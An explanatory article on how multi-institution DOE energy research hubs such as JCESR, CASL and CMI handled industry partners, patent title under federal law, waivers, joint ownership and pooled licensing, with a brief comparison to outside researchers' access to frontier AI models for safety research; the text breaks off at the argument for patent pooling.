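# Industry partnerships and intellectual property agreements in multi-institution energy research centres, and their use for public AI safety research

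## What the energy research centres are and why their partners need agreements

An Energy Innovation Hub is a large research centre that works on a single energy problem, funded by the US Department of Energy (DOE) in five-year terms. One institution leads each hub, and most of the researchers stay at their own national laboratories, universities and companies. DOE set up the first three hubs in 2010 to work on fuels from sunlight, energy-efficient buildings and nuclear reactor simulation, and added others later.

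The hubs were an experiment in organisation as well as science. *Energy Innovation Hub* (2012), the U.S. Department of Energy's call for applicants to run a battery hub, argued that the usual "staged" model, with separate bodies handling discovery, development, demonstration and deployment, was unlikely to deliver at the scale and pace needed. The department wanted one team under one scientific leadership, and named the Manhattan Project and Bell Laboratories among its models. The team was to reduce the technical risk enough that industry would develop and sell the results itself. A hub therefore needs companies from the start, and companies that work on the same problem are often competitors. Three hubs show how partners dealt with this competition.

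### Three centres

The Joint Center for Energy Storage Research (JCESR), led by Argonne National Laboratory, looked for successors to lithium-ion batteries from 2012 to 2023. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Industrial Consortia Initiative Case Study* (2015) lists as partners five national laboratories, five universities and four private organisations: Dow, Applied Materials, Johnson Controls and the non-profit Clean Energy Trust. About 80 other "affiliates" followed the work but had no seat in its governance. JCESR aimed to develop, within five years, a battery with five times the energy density of commercial ones at one-fifth of the cost. DOE renewed the centre in 2018 and spent $240 million on it over ten years. In Argonne National Laboratory's *JCESR Concludes Decade-Long Mission, Leaves Lasting Impact on Battery Science*, the last director, Venkat Srinivasan, counted more than 1,000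 publications, 66 inventions and three start-up companies, but did not claim a battery that met the original goal.

The Consortium for Advanced Simulation of Light Water Reactors (CASL), which Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee led from 2010 to 2020, had a more definite product, a software package called VERA. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *CASL*, VERA simulates a working reactor down to the single fuel rod, in cores that may hold more than 50,000 rods. The ten founding partners were four national laboratories, three universities, the reactor maker Westinghouse, the Tennessee Valley Authority (a utility) and the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that does research for the power industry. CASL (2020) put its total spending at $232 million. About $175 million of that went on research and development, with 55% for the laboratories, 29% for universities and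 16% for industry. The Electric Power Research Institute took the first commercial licence in March 2020, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *VERA nuclear reactor simulation software licensed commercially for first time* (2020). By September CASL had issued six such licences, with eleven pending. DOE then merged the work into an older programme for nuclear simulation.

The Critical Materials Institute (CMI) dates from 2013 and works on metals whose supply is at risk, such as the neodymium and dysprosium in the magnets of wind turbines and electric cars. Ames Laboratory in Iowa leads it. Its founding fact sheet lists four national laboratories, seven universities and seven companies, including General Electric and the rare-earth producer Molycorp. Its teams work on new ways to extract the metals, on materials to replace them and on recycling, rather than on a single product. The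 U.S. Department of Energy (2023) reported $255 million of federal money and $11.3 million of cost share over the first two terms, along with 41 patents and 20 licensed technologies. By then the membership had grown to 15 universities and 36 industry members, in addition to the four laboratories. In August 2023 DOE renewed CMI for a third term, which neither of the other two centres received, at up to $30 million a year.

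### Who runs a national laboratory

All three lead institutions are national laboratories. The government owns their sites and instruments but contracts with outside organisations to run them. The company UT-Battelle manages Oak Ridge, the University of Chicago operates Argonne, and Iowa State University operates Ames. A chemist at Ames is therefore an employee of the contractor, not a civil servant, which affects who owns her inventions under statute and the laboratory's contract.

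The arrangement also gives some institutions two roles. The University of Chicago was a partner university in JCESR and also operated its lead laboratory. Iowa State had both roles at CMI. An agreement between "the laboratory" and "the universities" can therefore have related organisations on both sides.

### What there is to own

Intellectual property (IP) comes in several legal forms, and a single battery project can involve all of them. Suppose a chemical company has developed an electrolyte, the material that carries charged atoms between a battery's two electrodes.

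The company may hold a patent on a new salt in the mixture. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for 20 years from the filing date, and in return the owner must publish how the invention works. The company also has copyright in the program it wrote to predict how the electrolyte ages. Copyright bars others from copying the code, though anyone may write a new program from the same equations. The exact proportions of the mixture and the way the company purifies it are a trade secret, which is information that has value because competitors lack it and that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The company has a legal remedy if someone steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it confidential, but not if a competitor works out the recipe independently. Once the recipe is public, the protection is permanently lost.

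All of this is background IP, which a party owned before the joint work or made outside it. Now suppose that the company and a university chemist, working together in a hub, find an additive that lets the electrolyte work with a magnesium electrode. The additive is resulting IP, because it came out of the joint work. (DOE's own documents mostly call this "foreground IP".)

The two are hard to separate in practice. If the additive works only in the company's electrolyte, a licence to the additive alone is useless. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Intellectual Property Management* (2016), guidance for teams applying for its funding, sets out several ways to handle this. The partners can agree that nobody gets any right to background IP. They can instead require its owner to identify it, to license it as far as the research needs it, or to license it as far as members need it to use the results.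 The last option can be a heavy burden for a company, which might have to license its main product to a fellow member so that the member can use a minor additive.

The most important form of IP also differs between the centres. VERA is software, so copyright and control of the code matter a great deal. CMI's extraction methods and alloys are well suited to patents. JCESR promised to publish its basic knowledge of battery materials in open journals and databases, but it still had to decide what to patent first.

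### Four parties with different aims

Universities need to publish. A doctoral student has to show a thesis to examiners and a young professor is judged on papers, so a result that must stay secret is of little use to either. Universities also like to earn licence income, and DOE expects in its guidance that they will want to be free to license to anyone, inside or outside the team.

Companies want an advantage over their competitors. U.S. Department of Energy officials expect them to ask for permanent, royalty-free licences to the results and tight limits on licensing to outsiders, in exchange for paying a large part of the costs. The payment side of that bargain fits the hubs poorly. CMI's whole cost share over two terms was about 4% of the combined total, so its companies probably contributed less cash than knowledge, materials and a route to market. That makes their fear of leaks more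 important, because knowledge can leak. The fear is also reasonable, because competitors can be partners in the same hub. Westinghouse, a founding partner of CASL, sells reactor fuel, and so do Framatome and Global Nuclear Fuel, which are both on CASL's list of contributing partners.

National laboratories are public institutions, so they cannot favour a company just because it approached them first. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Quadrennial Technology Review 2015* lists "fairness of opportunity" among the rules for how laboratories transfer technology, along with managing conflicts of interest and giving preference to US industry. A laboratory that quietly gave its best results to one partner would breach the fairness rule, however helpful that partner had been.

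Finally, the government wants somebody to use the results, preferably in the United States, and has less reason to care which company profits. The preference for domestic use can stop a deal. George Crabtree, JCESR's founding director, told a congressional committee that JCESR had pursued a licence for about a year and then dropped it because the rights might eventually have passed to foreign entities (Crabtree, 2015, *Written Statement of George Crabtree*).

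These aims can conflict once a project has something valuable in it. In the electrolyte example, suppose the company brings its secret recipe to a hub project with a university group, a national laboratory and a second battery maker. It has to reveal the recipe, because nobody can explain why a test cell fails without knowing what is in it. A year later, a doctoral student traces the failures to an impurity and finds an additive that prevents them. She wants to publish, and reviewers will ask for the composition, which the company wants left out. The second battery maker's engineers attended the same meetings and learned which mixtures fail. This saves them months of work, though they have copied nothing that a court could recognise. A third firm, from outside the hub, then asks the laboratory for a licence to use the additive in grid storage. The laboratory has a duty to consider the request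 fairly, but the company would prefer an exclusive licence for itself, and DOE would object if the company got one and then didn't use the additive.

These demands are all reasonable, but no arrangement fully satisfies all of them. A company that expects this can decline to join, or it can join and contribute last year's electrolyte. The second outcome may be worse for the hub, which then spends public money on a material that the company no longer plans to sell.

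### The trouble with selling a secret

The company's caution reflects a general problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they already have it and no longer need to pay for it.

Suppose the recipe would be worth $10 million to a battery maker if it works and nothing if it does not. The battery maker has only the company's claims to go on and puts the chance that the recipe works at one in five, so it will offer at most $2 million. The company has run the tests and knows that the recipe works, so it refuses. It could convince the battery maker by showing it the recipe, but the battery maker might then offer nothing, because it would already have what it wanted to buy. As a result, the two miss a sale that would have left both better off.

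Patents are one answer, since the owner of a patent can show an invention to anybody and still charge for its use. They do little for know-how, such as the purification method, because its use is hard to police inside a competitor's factory. Owners usually protect know-how with a non-disclosure agreement, in which the buyer promises, before seeing anything, to keep the information confidential and use it only for an agreed purpose. This protection is also limited, because the owner must be able to show that the buyer broke the promise, and knowledge of what does not work leaves hardly any trace in a finished product.

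Arrow's problem is harder for a research centre than for a buyer and a seller, because the company must disclose its secret at the outset in return for rights in results that do not exist yet. The partners can only settle the terms in advance. JCESR's members signed their IP management plan, which covered ownership, licensing and confidentiality, before they submitted their proposal to DOE. They also signed a single non-disclosure agreement covering all discussions of JCESR's work among members. Fourteen institutions form 91 pairs, so they could otherwise have needed dozens of separate contracts. Anyone who later took JCESR money had to accept both documents. Crabtree, JCESR's director, credited this policy with the number of projects that involved more than one institution. He was defending his own centre and had no hub without such a policy to compare it with, but the effect is plausible,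 because a researcher who knows that a colleague elsewhere has signed the same agreement does not have to call a lawyer before sending him data.

These agreements also have to work as companies join and leave. SpinTek Filtration, one of CMI's seven founding companies, was not on the member list that the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) printed in 2015, while Eck Industries and United Technologies Research Center had joined. A company that leaves still knows what it learned there, and one that joins will want to know which earlier work it may use. In its guidance, DOE tells teams to settle both points in the plan, along with a procedure for disputes.

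Public research on AI safety, which asks how AI systems can fail or do harm and how to prevent it, raises a similar question. The most capable general-purpose models belong to a few companies, the frontier AI developers. They generally treat the details of training and the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, as trade secrets. An outside researcher can study only as much of the model as the developer allows. She will want to publish what she finds, the developer will worry about what competitors or attackers could learn from it, and a public body that pays for the work will want every developer to benefit. A battery chemist who cannot get one company's electrolyte can often make progress with another, but a researcher who wants to know whether a particular commercial model is safe has to examine that model.

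## Who owns an invention made in a shared centre

The members of a hub can settle many things among themselves, but federal law decides who first gets title, or legal ownership, to an invention made with U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) money. The law treats universities, small companies and large companies differently. DOE set out these rules in its 2012 call for the battery hub and asked every applicant for an IP management plan that complied with them.

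The government's rules cover any invention that a participant conceives or first reduces to practice in the funded work. Reducing an invention to practice means making it and showing that it works. If a company thought of a new electrolyte years ago but first mixed and tested it in a hub project, the rules cover that electrolyte.

### Title before any waiver

Ownership is simplest for universities, other non-profit organisations and small businesses. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets them keep title to what their own employees invent with federal money. Congress expected that owning the results would encourage more organisations to take part in federal research and to work harder to bring those results to market.

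Large companies working for DOE fall under an older law, the Federal Nonnuclear Energy Research and Development Act of 1974. Its patent section, 42 U.S.C. 5908, gives the government title to their inventions unless the Secretary of Energy waives it. The section also requires a company to promptly report any invention or improvement made under its contract, with full technical details. DOE applied the section to large members of the battery hub even if they received no government money, so a company that paid all its own costs could still lose title to its inventions.

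Large firms get better patent terms from most other agencies than from the Department of Energy (DOE). In 1987 President Reagan ordered agencies to extend the Bayh-Dole treatment to large firms as far as the law allowed. DOE's *Class Waiver of Patent Rights to Inventions* (2022) explains that the 1974 Act rules this out for DOE's financial awards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an award to a large firm without a waiver must still contain a clause making DOE the owner of inventions made under the award.

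The laboratory's management and operating contract governs who owns its employees' inventions, and the patent clause in that contract depends on what kind of organization runs the laboratory. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition regulations* provided one clause for non-profit contractors and two for companies. Large companies whose contracts made them responsible for technology transfer would probably receive title through a waiver. Argonne's contractor, UChicago Argonne, is a non-profit, so it can normally keep title to what an Argonne chemist invents.

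### How a large company keeps title

A company can ask DOE for an advance waiver, which covers any invention it may make under an award, or wait until it has made an invention and ask for a waiver for that invention alone. DOE can also issue a class waiver, so that the large firms in a programme don't each have to apply.

The U.S. Department of Energy expected a class waiver to cover most of the large companies in the battery hub. To qualify, a company would have to pay at least 20% of the costs and agree either to manufacture the new technology substantially in the United States or to provide the country with some other economic benefit.

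The payment was no extra burden, because the Department of Energy (DOE) required it of every for-profit member anyway. If a company's part of the research cost $2 million, the company would pay $400,000 and DOE would pay the other $1.6 million. Under DOE's *Advance Class Waiver of Patent Rights for Technology*, a firm could do research in the earlier hub on fuels from sunlight without paying anything, but it had to pay 20% if it wanted to keep title to its inventions.

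It is unclear whether DOE issued the waiver it foresaw for the battery hub, though its earlier practice makes this likely. The fuels hub had its waiver, and DOE wrote another *Advance Class Waiver of Patent Rights for Technology* for the 2010 call on energy-efficient buildings. DOE's public list, *Class Patent Waivers*, also has an entry for CASL. Without a class waiver, a company such as Dow could have applied for its own waiver up to 30 days after the award took effect. If it missed that deadline or DOE refused, it could still have asked for title to each invention as it arose.

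DOE's regulations require it to justify a waiver. It considers, among other things, whether the company would take part without one, what the company has already invested and how the waiver would affect competition. In its 2022 waiver for programmes of the Office of Science, which runs the battery hubs, DOE answered these questions for all qualifying domestic firms at once. It argued that the first company to sell a new technology takes a large risk, and is less likely to take it if competitors can copy the product as soon as a market exists. It saw no harm to competition, because a waiver helps one technology reach the market without holding back its rivals. This argument about competition is convincing when several battery chemistries compete, but much less so if one invention turns out to be the only practical route.

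### What the government keeps

A company with a waiver owns its invention subject to several conditions. The Department of Energy's *Standard Intellectual Property (IP) Provisions for Financial Assistance Awards* (2023), written for an award to the United States Advanced Battery Consortium, sets them out in full. The large American carmakers fund battery research through the consortium.

The government keeps a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the invention anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on its behalf. The Army could hire a supplier to build batteries with the new electrolyte for Army vehicles, and nobody would owe the owner a royalty. But the supplier would need a licence from the owner to sell the same batteries to the public.

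DOE also holds march-in rights, which let it force the owner to license somebody else on reasonable terms. It can use them in any of these cases:

- The owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use.
- The owner and its licensees do not reasonably meet a health or safety need.
- They do not meet a requirement for public use that federal regulations impose.
- The owner did not obtain the required promise of US manufacture from an exclusive licensee, or the licensee broke it.

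If the owner refuses, DOE can grant the licence itself. No federal agency used this power in the first forty years after the Bayh-Dole Act.

Missing a deadline is a more ordinary way to lose a patent. The company must tell DOE about an invention within six months, decide within another eight whether it wants title, and file a patent application within a year of that decision. It has less time if it has already published the invention or put it on sale. If it doesn't report the invention or claim title in time, the government becomes the owner.

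### The negotiable alternative

An applicant that disliked these terms could ask for a technology investment agreement, a flexible contract that the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) uses to attract companies that usually avoid government work. Neither the Bayh-Dole Act nor the 1974 Act sets patent rights under such an agreement, so the parties negotiate them. DOE was also willing to discuss shared IP and privileged access to results, in proportion to what the companies paid, but it warned that some information from the hub would still become public.

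This freedom cost more, because the private members of such an agreement were to pay at least half the cost wherever practicable. A company that paid half of its $2 million project would put in $1 million instead of $400,000. When it applied, the company could not know whether the extra $600,000 would get it such an agreement, because DOE's contracting officer decided whether to offer one only after selecting the winner.

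DOE reserved these agreements for applicants other than its own laboratories. Argonne was the applicant for the hub's main award, so it could not request one. A consortium led by Dow could have requested one with Argonne as a member.

### Which terms reached whom

Because Argonne led JCESR, DOE authorised its work under the contract that already governed the laboratory. That contract determined Argonne's patent rights and the procedure for disputes with DOE. If a university or company had won the competition, DOE would have signed a cooperative agreement with it instead. The other four national laboratories in JCESR received their money directly from DOE and worked under their own contracts, so Argonne did not need to pass patent terms down to them.

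Universities and companies needed subcontracts, and the patent clause in each depended on the kind of organisation that signed it. A university's subcontract would carry the Bayh-Dole terms, while Dow's would give title to the government, or to Dow if a waiver applied.

A lead institution cannot use subcontracts to collect everyone's patents, because the Department of Energy's standard terms forbid an award recipient from demanding rights in a subcontractor's inventions in exchange for the subcontract. Members who want one office to manage their patents have to agree to it separately. JCESR's members dealt with this in their own plan.

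A company that joins a laboratory-led hub can find it hard to tell from the published call what patent rights it will have. In its next call for battery hubs, *Energy Innovation Hub Program* (2023), the Department of Energy (DOE) told laboratories that none of the call's administrative provisions would apply to them or their subcontractors. The 2022 class waiver does cover large firms that work under a laboratory, but as participants in a financial assistance agreement, and DOE makes no separate agreement of that kind when a laboratory wins. A company in Dow's place would be wise to get the patent clause confirmed in writing before its engineers start work.

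### One electrolyte, three inventors

Suppose that an Argonne chemist, a university postdoc and a Dow engineer jointly invent an electrolyte in the hub. Under US law an invention belongs at first to the people who made it, but all three have signed agreements that transfer their rights to their employers. The rules above then give the following owners:

| Inventor | Rule that decides title | Owner if Dow has no waiver | Owner if Dow has a waiver |
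|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne chemist | Argonne's contract with DOE | UChicago Argonne | UChicago Argonne |
| University postdoc | Bayh-Dole Act | The university | The university |
| Dow engineer | 42 U.S.C. 5908 | The US government | Dow |

Either way, the patent has three owners. Each owns a share in the whole patent, even if its own inventor contributed only a small part of the idea. Unless they agree otherwise, section 262 of the US patent statute lets each owner make, use and sell the electrolyte without asking the others or sharing the income with them. Courts also allow each owner to grant non-exclusive licences alone. But all three must consent to an exclusive licence and, in general, to a lawsuit against a company that copies the electrolyte.

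The University of New Mexico's licensing arm sued the chipmaker Intel over a patent it co-owned with the contractor for Sandia National Laboratories. A court dismissed the case under the rule on lawsuits because the contractor declined to join, and the federal appeals court for patent cases upheld the dismissal in 2014.

If Dow has no waiver, it can normally still make and sell the electrolyte. Under DOE's standard patent clauses, a large company keeps a non-exclusive, royalty-free licence when the government takes title to its invention, if the company reported the invention in time. But DOE can revoke or narrow that licence if Dow does not put the electrolyte to use and another firm applies for an exclusive licence. Dow also cannot stop the three owners from licensing its competitors.

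With a waiver, Dow sells the electrolyte as an owner rather than a licensee, but it still cannot keep competitors from using it. If Dow refuses to license it to a rival battery maker, the rival can ask the university, which is free to grant a licence. If the university wants $1 million, the rival can ask UChicago Argonne for a better price. UChicago Argonne would rather take $800,000 than nothing, and the university can then go lower. Two owners who both want licence income can bid the price down until it barely covers the cost of preparing the licence.

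Cheap licences may suit DOE, which wants people to use the electrolyte, but they suit Dow much less if it has to build an expensive factory before it can sell the electrolyte. A waiver therefore gives a large firm only part of the protection from copying that DOE's own argument for waivers assumes. For a joint invention, Dow gets that protection only if the university and the laboratory contractor promise not to license anyone else, at least for the uses that matter to Dow.

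The owners in 2012 also had different duties about where to manufacture. Under its waiver, Dow would have to make the electrolyte substantially in the United States unless it and DOE agreed otherwise. The Bayh-Dole Act required much less of the university, which had to obtain a promise of US manufacture only from a company that received an exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States. The university could have given a non-exclusive licence to a firm that made the same electrolyte in South Korea, and that firm would then have competed with Dow without being bound by Dow's main restriction.

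### What the management plan had to contain

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) asked only that the plan address title to inventions and other IP among the members, within the rules described above. It did not tell applicants how to handle joint inventions, even though the law leaves co-owners so free to act against each other.

It was more specific about licensing, and required applicants to propose a simplified way for the hub to license its IP and to explain how members would divide royalties and shares in start-up companies after expenses. The hub also had to be able to license IP other than patents, such as software copyright, and to lend biological materials while keeping ownership of them. The overall plan had to serve the public interest in both publishing results and transferring technology quickly.

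DOE gave no instructions about background IP in this part of the call. Elsewhere it said it would not normally require a company to hand over or license software and data the company had developed entirely at its own expense. It made exceptions for whatever the hub needed to operate and for terms the parties specifically negotiated. A separate provision allowed members to protect some newly created data from disclosure for up to five years.

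The plan could affect which applicants won, because DOE's selecting official was to consider each applicant's approach to IP and technology transfer, along with factors such as the available funds. The scientific reviewers had no separate criterion for it, although they judged whether the applicant had an adequate plan for moving technology into the market. Applicants therefore had a reason to write a good plan, but DOE left them to decide how the plan should handle the hardest case, a patent with several owners.

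### The manufacturing rule of 2021 and the next battery hub

In June 2021, the Department of Energy (DOE) removed most of the difference in manufacturing duties by extending its stricter manufacturing condition to universities, other non-profits and small businesses. It used a power in the Bayh-Dole Act that lets an agency depart from the usual terms in exceptional circumstances. DOE's 2023 terms require organisations of any kind to ensure that products using their inventions are manufactured substantially in the United States. In the example, the university would now have to impose this condition on the South Korean firm too.

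DOE had already set this condition for large companies in its waiver for the fuels hub. According to its *Approval to Modify Class Waiver of Patent Rights to Inventions* (2021), it had also made a manufacturing provision a condition of a 2016 waiver for large firms in its energy efficiency and renewable energy programmes.

The Department of Energy (DOE) adopted stricter wording for the Office of Science in 2022. Under it, the duty to manufacture in the United States applies to products sold anywhere in the world and to every licence, exclusive or not. A company that wants an exemption must show with numbers that manufacturing in the United States is not commercially feasible. If another firm buys the company, its rights in the invention are suspended until DOE approves. A merger such as Dow's with DuPont in 2017 could trigger such a clause. A company that breaks the manufacturing promise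 can lose title to its invention, without keeping a licence to use it.

DOE was still including the 2021 rule in new awards in October 2023. Whether the rule applies unchanged in 2026 is uncertain, so anyone planning a new centre should check with DOE's patent lawyers before the members negotiate anything else.

The 2023 call for battery hubs also had a different scientific purpose. In 2012 the Department of Energy wanted working bench-top prototypes and some commercial effect within three to five years, but in 2023 it told applicants to focus on fundamental science. Argonne won again, with a hub named the Energy Storage Research Alliance. The laboratory's announcement on Business Wire, *Department of Energy selects Argonne to lead national energy storage hub*, describes a team from three national laboratories and 12 universities, with no companies. Whether large firms own the inventions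 matters much less in a centre of that kind.

### Whether the conditions keep large companies away

A large company has good reasons to dislike these terms. It starts without title to its own inventions, and to get it the company must pay part of the cost, accept limits on where it can build factories, and send DOE an annual report on sales, royalties and manufacturing sites. A multinational firm with most of its plants in Asia may decide that a patent on these terms isn't worth having. Because of the preference for domestic use, JCESR also lost the licence that Crabtree described to Congress.

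Yet the conditions do not put off large firms in general. Dow, Applied Materials and Johnson Controls became partners in JCESR after DOE had published its conditions, and the carmakers' consortium took an award in 2023 that contained the stricter version. DOE has also let large firms keep title to their inventions on broadly similar terms in its renewable energy programmes, and in its agency for high-risk energy research, ARPA-E, since 2013.

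This evidence is seriously limited because it covers only the companies that accepted. Nobody published a list of those that read the 2012 call and chose not to take part. The newer battery hub has no companies on its research team, but its terms may not be the reason, since a centre for fundamental science would probably attract fewer companies on any terms. DOE's own case for waivers rests mainly on the reasoning behind the Bayh-Dole Act and on its experience with earlier requests, which also came from companies that wanted to take part.

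The conditions probably affect what companies bring to the hub more than whether they join. DOE's standard terms give the government no rights in inventions that a company made entirely outside the project, so a finished and tested product is fairly safe. But if a promising idea is first tested successfully in the hub, it comes under DOE's rules. A careful patent lawyer at Dow would therefore tell the engineers to test their best ideas in Dow's own labs first, and to bring to the hub only those that had already worked or that Dow could share without much loss.

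## Pooling patents and licensing them through one office

Members of a hub who own a patent together can each license it alone, and may undercut each other until a licence earns them almost nothing. If they own separate patents that are all needed for one product, the manufacturer has to negotiate with every owner. JCESR tried to avoid both problems by pooling its members' patents and having one office at Argonne license them all.

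### How JCESR's plan worked

JCESR does not appear to have published its IP management plan. The fullest description is the 2015 case study, a favourable account that the people then running the hub wrote for the U.S. Department of Energy.

The members signed the plan before they applied for funding, so they knew who would own an invention before anybody had made it. The timing probably made agreement easier, because a member that already held a valuable patent would have bargained harder. In 2012 no member could tell whose chemists would make the valuable discovery, so each had a reason to accept rules that treated all owners alike.

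Once research began, JCESR's IP office compared the hub's areas of work with the members' abilities, what companies might want to buy, and other possible sources of funding. The hub's leaders used the results to decide which areas to examine more closely.

The pool had three sources:

- inventions that members made with the hub's federal money
- inventions from research that outside sponsors paid for, where these were available for broad licensing
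- background IP that members contributed.

JCESR's pooling of background IP, which it called a novel feature, had a partial precedent. CESMII's *Intellectual Property Management Plan Guidance* (2005), a template for research teams, already listed licences to background IP among the terms members could adopt. Those licences covered what the team needed for its own work, whereas JCESR also offered its pool to companies outside the hub.

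Argonne had the authority to license everything in the pool to both members and non-members. The plan gave the industrial members no exclusive rights in advance. Dow, for example, could not count on being the only company to use a new electrolyte, although Argonne could presumably still grant an exclusive licence later if that was the best way to get the electrolyte to market. Other centres promise companies more. CISTAR, a university-led engineering research centre, gives its "gold" members the first claim on new IP through a 240-day option.

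JCESR also had an IP management council, led by the hub's IP and business development manager, with one representative from each member institution. The council dealt with IP problems that hindered joint work and helped decide how to commercialise inventions. The BioEnergy Science Center, another U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) centre, had a similar "commercialization council" of technology-transfer staff from its partners. In its summary of JCESR's terms, the DOE described Argonne as a single licensing agent that acted in consultation with all partners. This consultation may not have given a member the power to stop a licence it disliked.

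In its case study, JCESR did not disclose how members divided licence income, which background patents they contributed or whether they could withdraw a patent later. A company's lawyer would want to know all of this before signing.

### What members can share

A "patent pool" can mean several things, and the differences affect both the owners and their customers.

Members can pool title, so that all of them own every invention, even those they had no part in. According to the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE), the plan for the Carbon Capture Simulation Initiative, a DOE software project, made its five national laboratories and five universities co-owners of everything the project developed. Pooling title extends the problems of joint ownership, over lawsuits as well as licences, to every patent, so the members still need a further agreement to act together. The carbon capture project therefore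 also had a single point of contact for licences.

Members can instead keep their own patents and pool only the authority to license them. At the Joint BioEnergy Institute, a DOE centre for biofuels research, each member owned its inventions and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory could license them all on the members' behalf. JCESR's plan seems to have been similar, because it set out in advance who would own each invention and made Argonne responsible for licensing.

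In a cross-licence, two owners give each other permission to use their patents. If Dow has a patent on a salt and Johnson Controls has one on a cell design, a cross-licence lets both build the complete battery. Another battery maker would still have to approach each company for a licence.

| Arrangement | Who owns the patents | Whom an outside company asks |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled title | All members jointly | Any owner, unless they appoint one office |
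| Pooled licensing authority | The member entitled to each invention | One office |
| Cross-licence | The member entitled to each invention | Each owner separately |

Pooling licensing authority also solves the problem of the jointly owned electrolyte. If Argonne's contractor, the university and Dow all agree to license only through Argonne, a rival battery maker can no longer make the owners compete to offer it better terms, and Argonne can offer an exclusive licence because all the owners have consented.

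### Dividing the income from a licence

An example with invented figures shows what the members then have to settle. Argonne licenses the electrolyte to a grid battery company for $100,000 on signing plus a 3% royalty on sales. The company sells $10 million worth of batteries in the first year, so it pays a $300,000 royalty, for a total of $400,000.

Argonne first recovers the $70,000 it spent on obtaining patents in several countries and the $30,000 it spent on lawyers to negotiate the licence. That leaves $300,000 for three owners: Argonne's contractor, the university and Dow, which has a patent waiver in this example.

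The simplest rule is to divide the licensing income equally. The members could also divide it according to each inventor's contribution, say 50% for Argonne's chemist, 30% for the postdoc and 20% for Dow's engineer. If the electrolyte works only with a salt that Dow patented before joining, and the licence covers that patent too, the members might give Dow half of the income for the salt and divide the rest equally.

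| Rule for dividing $300,000 | Argonne's contractor | University | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| By contribution to the electrolyte | $150,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 |
| Half for Dow's salt, the rest equally | $50,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

Dow receives more than three times as much from the same licence under the last rule as under the one before it. No formula is obviously right, because nobody can say how much of a battery's value comes from the salt and how much from the rest of the electrolyte.

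The carbon capture project divided any royalties equally among its five national laboratories. Each would have received $60,000 of the $300,000, and the universities would apparently have received nothing, although they were co-owners. An equal split is simple to administer, but it gives a laboratory little reason to offer its best work to the pool.

Expenses can also cause disputes. Most patents earn nothing, and somebody has to pay for the applications before anyone knows which patents will make money. The Joint BioEnergy Institute's leaders decided whether the centre would pay for each application, according to the Department of Energy (2015). If an office uses income from a successful patent to cover the cost of failed ones, the owners of the successful patent subsidise the others.

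The members also need a rule for what happens after the hub closes, because a patent can outlast the hub's funding. For its bioenergy research centres, the Department of Energy asked for plans that would give any remaining benefits to the owner of the licensed IP if a centre was not continued. It also asked for a plan to manage conflicts of interest. JCESR had an obvious conflict, because Argonne's contractor owned some of the patents that Argonne was licensing on behalf of all the members. An office in that position could be tempted to promote its own patents first.

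The battery makers LG Energy Solution and Panasonic avoided that conflict when they combined more than 5,000 patents for licensing. Flaherty reported in *Patent pool created for leading battery makers* that they use an independent company, Tulip Innovation, to license the patents. A hub with a few dozen patents could hardly afford a separate company.

### One contact for CASL's software

CASL needed a single office more because its main product, the VERA software package, combined code from several institutions. The Department of Energy's *Technology Transition Case Study* (2015) names the Oak Ridge, Idaho and Los Alamos laboratories and the University of Michigan as the software's four main owners. CASL's members could keep title to their inventions and claim copyright in their code. The department's *Statement of Considerations* for CASL waived the government's patent rights in subcontractors'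 inventions and approved the subcontractors' copyright claims in advance. A utility that wanted to run the complete package could therefore have needed permission from all four owners.

The owners dealt with this through an inter-institutional agreement that made UT-Battelle, Oak Ridge's contractor, the single contact for outside users. Los Alamos announced the agreement in March 2015 in a release that R&D World published as *Boosting light-water reactor research* (2015). Kathleen McDonald, who handled software licensing at Los Alamos, called it "the culmination of a lengthy effort" by all the code's authors.

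It is not quite clear when the four owners finished negotiating. CASL's case study, from June 2015, still described their agreement on sublicensing terms as under development. The case study may have reused older text, or the owners may have agreed on a single contact before they settled the commercial details. In either case, they needed most of CASL's first five-year term to reach an agreement.

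CASL's partners signed a master IP agreement at the start but, unlike JCESR's members, left the licensing of their joint product until much later. CASL's managers seem to have regretted the delay. They advised future hubs to "aggressively" pursue agreements on background IP, licensing and derivative works (new programs built from existing code).

Licensing terms varied between programs, even though there was a single contact. Oak Ridge could license code only on conditions its owners accepted, and only with DOE's approval. Hydra-TH, a Los Alamos program that simulates coolant flow, came with an open-source licence, while MAMBA, also from Los Alamos, was available only for research and subject to agreements with the partners.

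CASL also treated background IP more cautiously than JCESR. Its partners listed the older software and inventions they were bringing in, along with any restrictions on their use, and CASL kept the list up to date. But a company outside CASL needed a separate licence from the owner of any background IP. This is less convenient for the company, but much easier for owners to accept because they still choose their own customers.

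CASL planned separate licences for government, testing, non-commercial and commercial use. The planned commercial licence barred companies from sharing VERA outside their own organisation. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's announcement, the first commercial licence, granted to the Electric Power Research Institute in 2020, was broad enough for the institute to use VERA in services for its member utilities. CASL was still developing and testing the software in the five years between the inter-institutional agreement and that licence, so the gap doesn't show that the agreement failed.

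A single licensing office cannot remove legal restrictions either. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Available for widespread use*, individual users of VERA must be US citizens or permanent residents living in the United States, and must sign a licence and an export control agreement.

In December 2024 CASL's sponsor, DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy, adopted a preference for releasing the technology it funds to the public with few or no IP restrictions, or for licensing it non-exclusively. This applies to all of the office's research (Department of Energy, 2024). A successor to CASL would probably have less licence income to divide, and its members would have less to negotiate about.

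### The argument for pooling

The case for a pool like JCESR's depends on four claims:

1. A useful product needs patents or software from several owners.
2. Bargaining with each owner separately is costly enough to stop worthwhile products.
3. One office saves more in bargaining than it costs to set up and run.
4. Owners will contribute their valuable IP.

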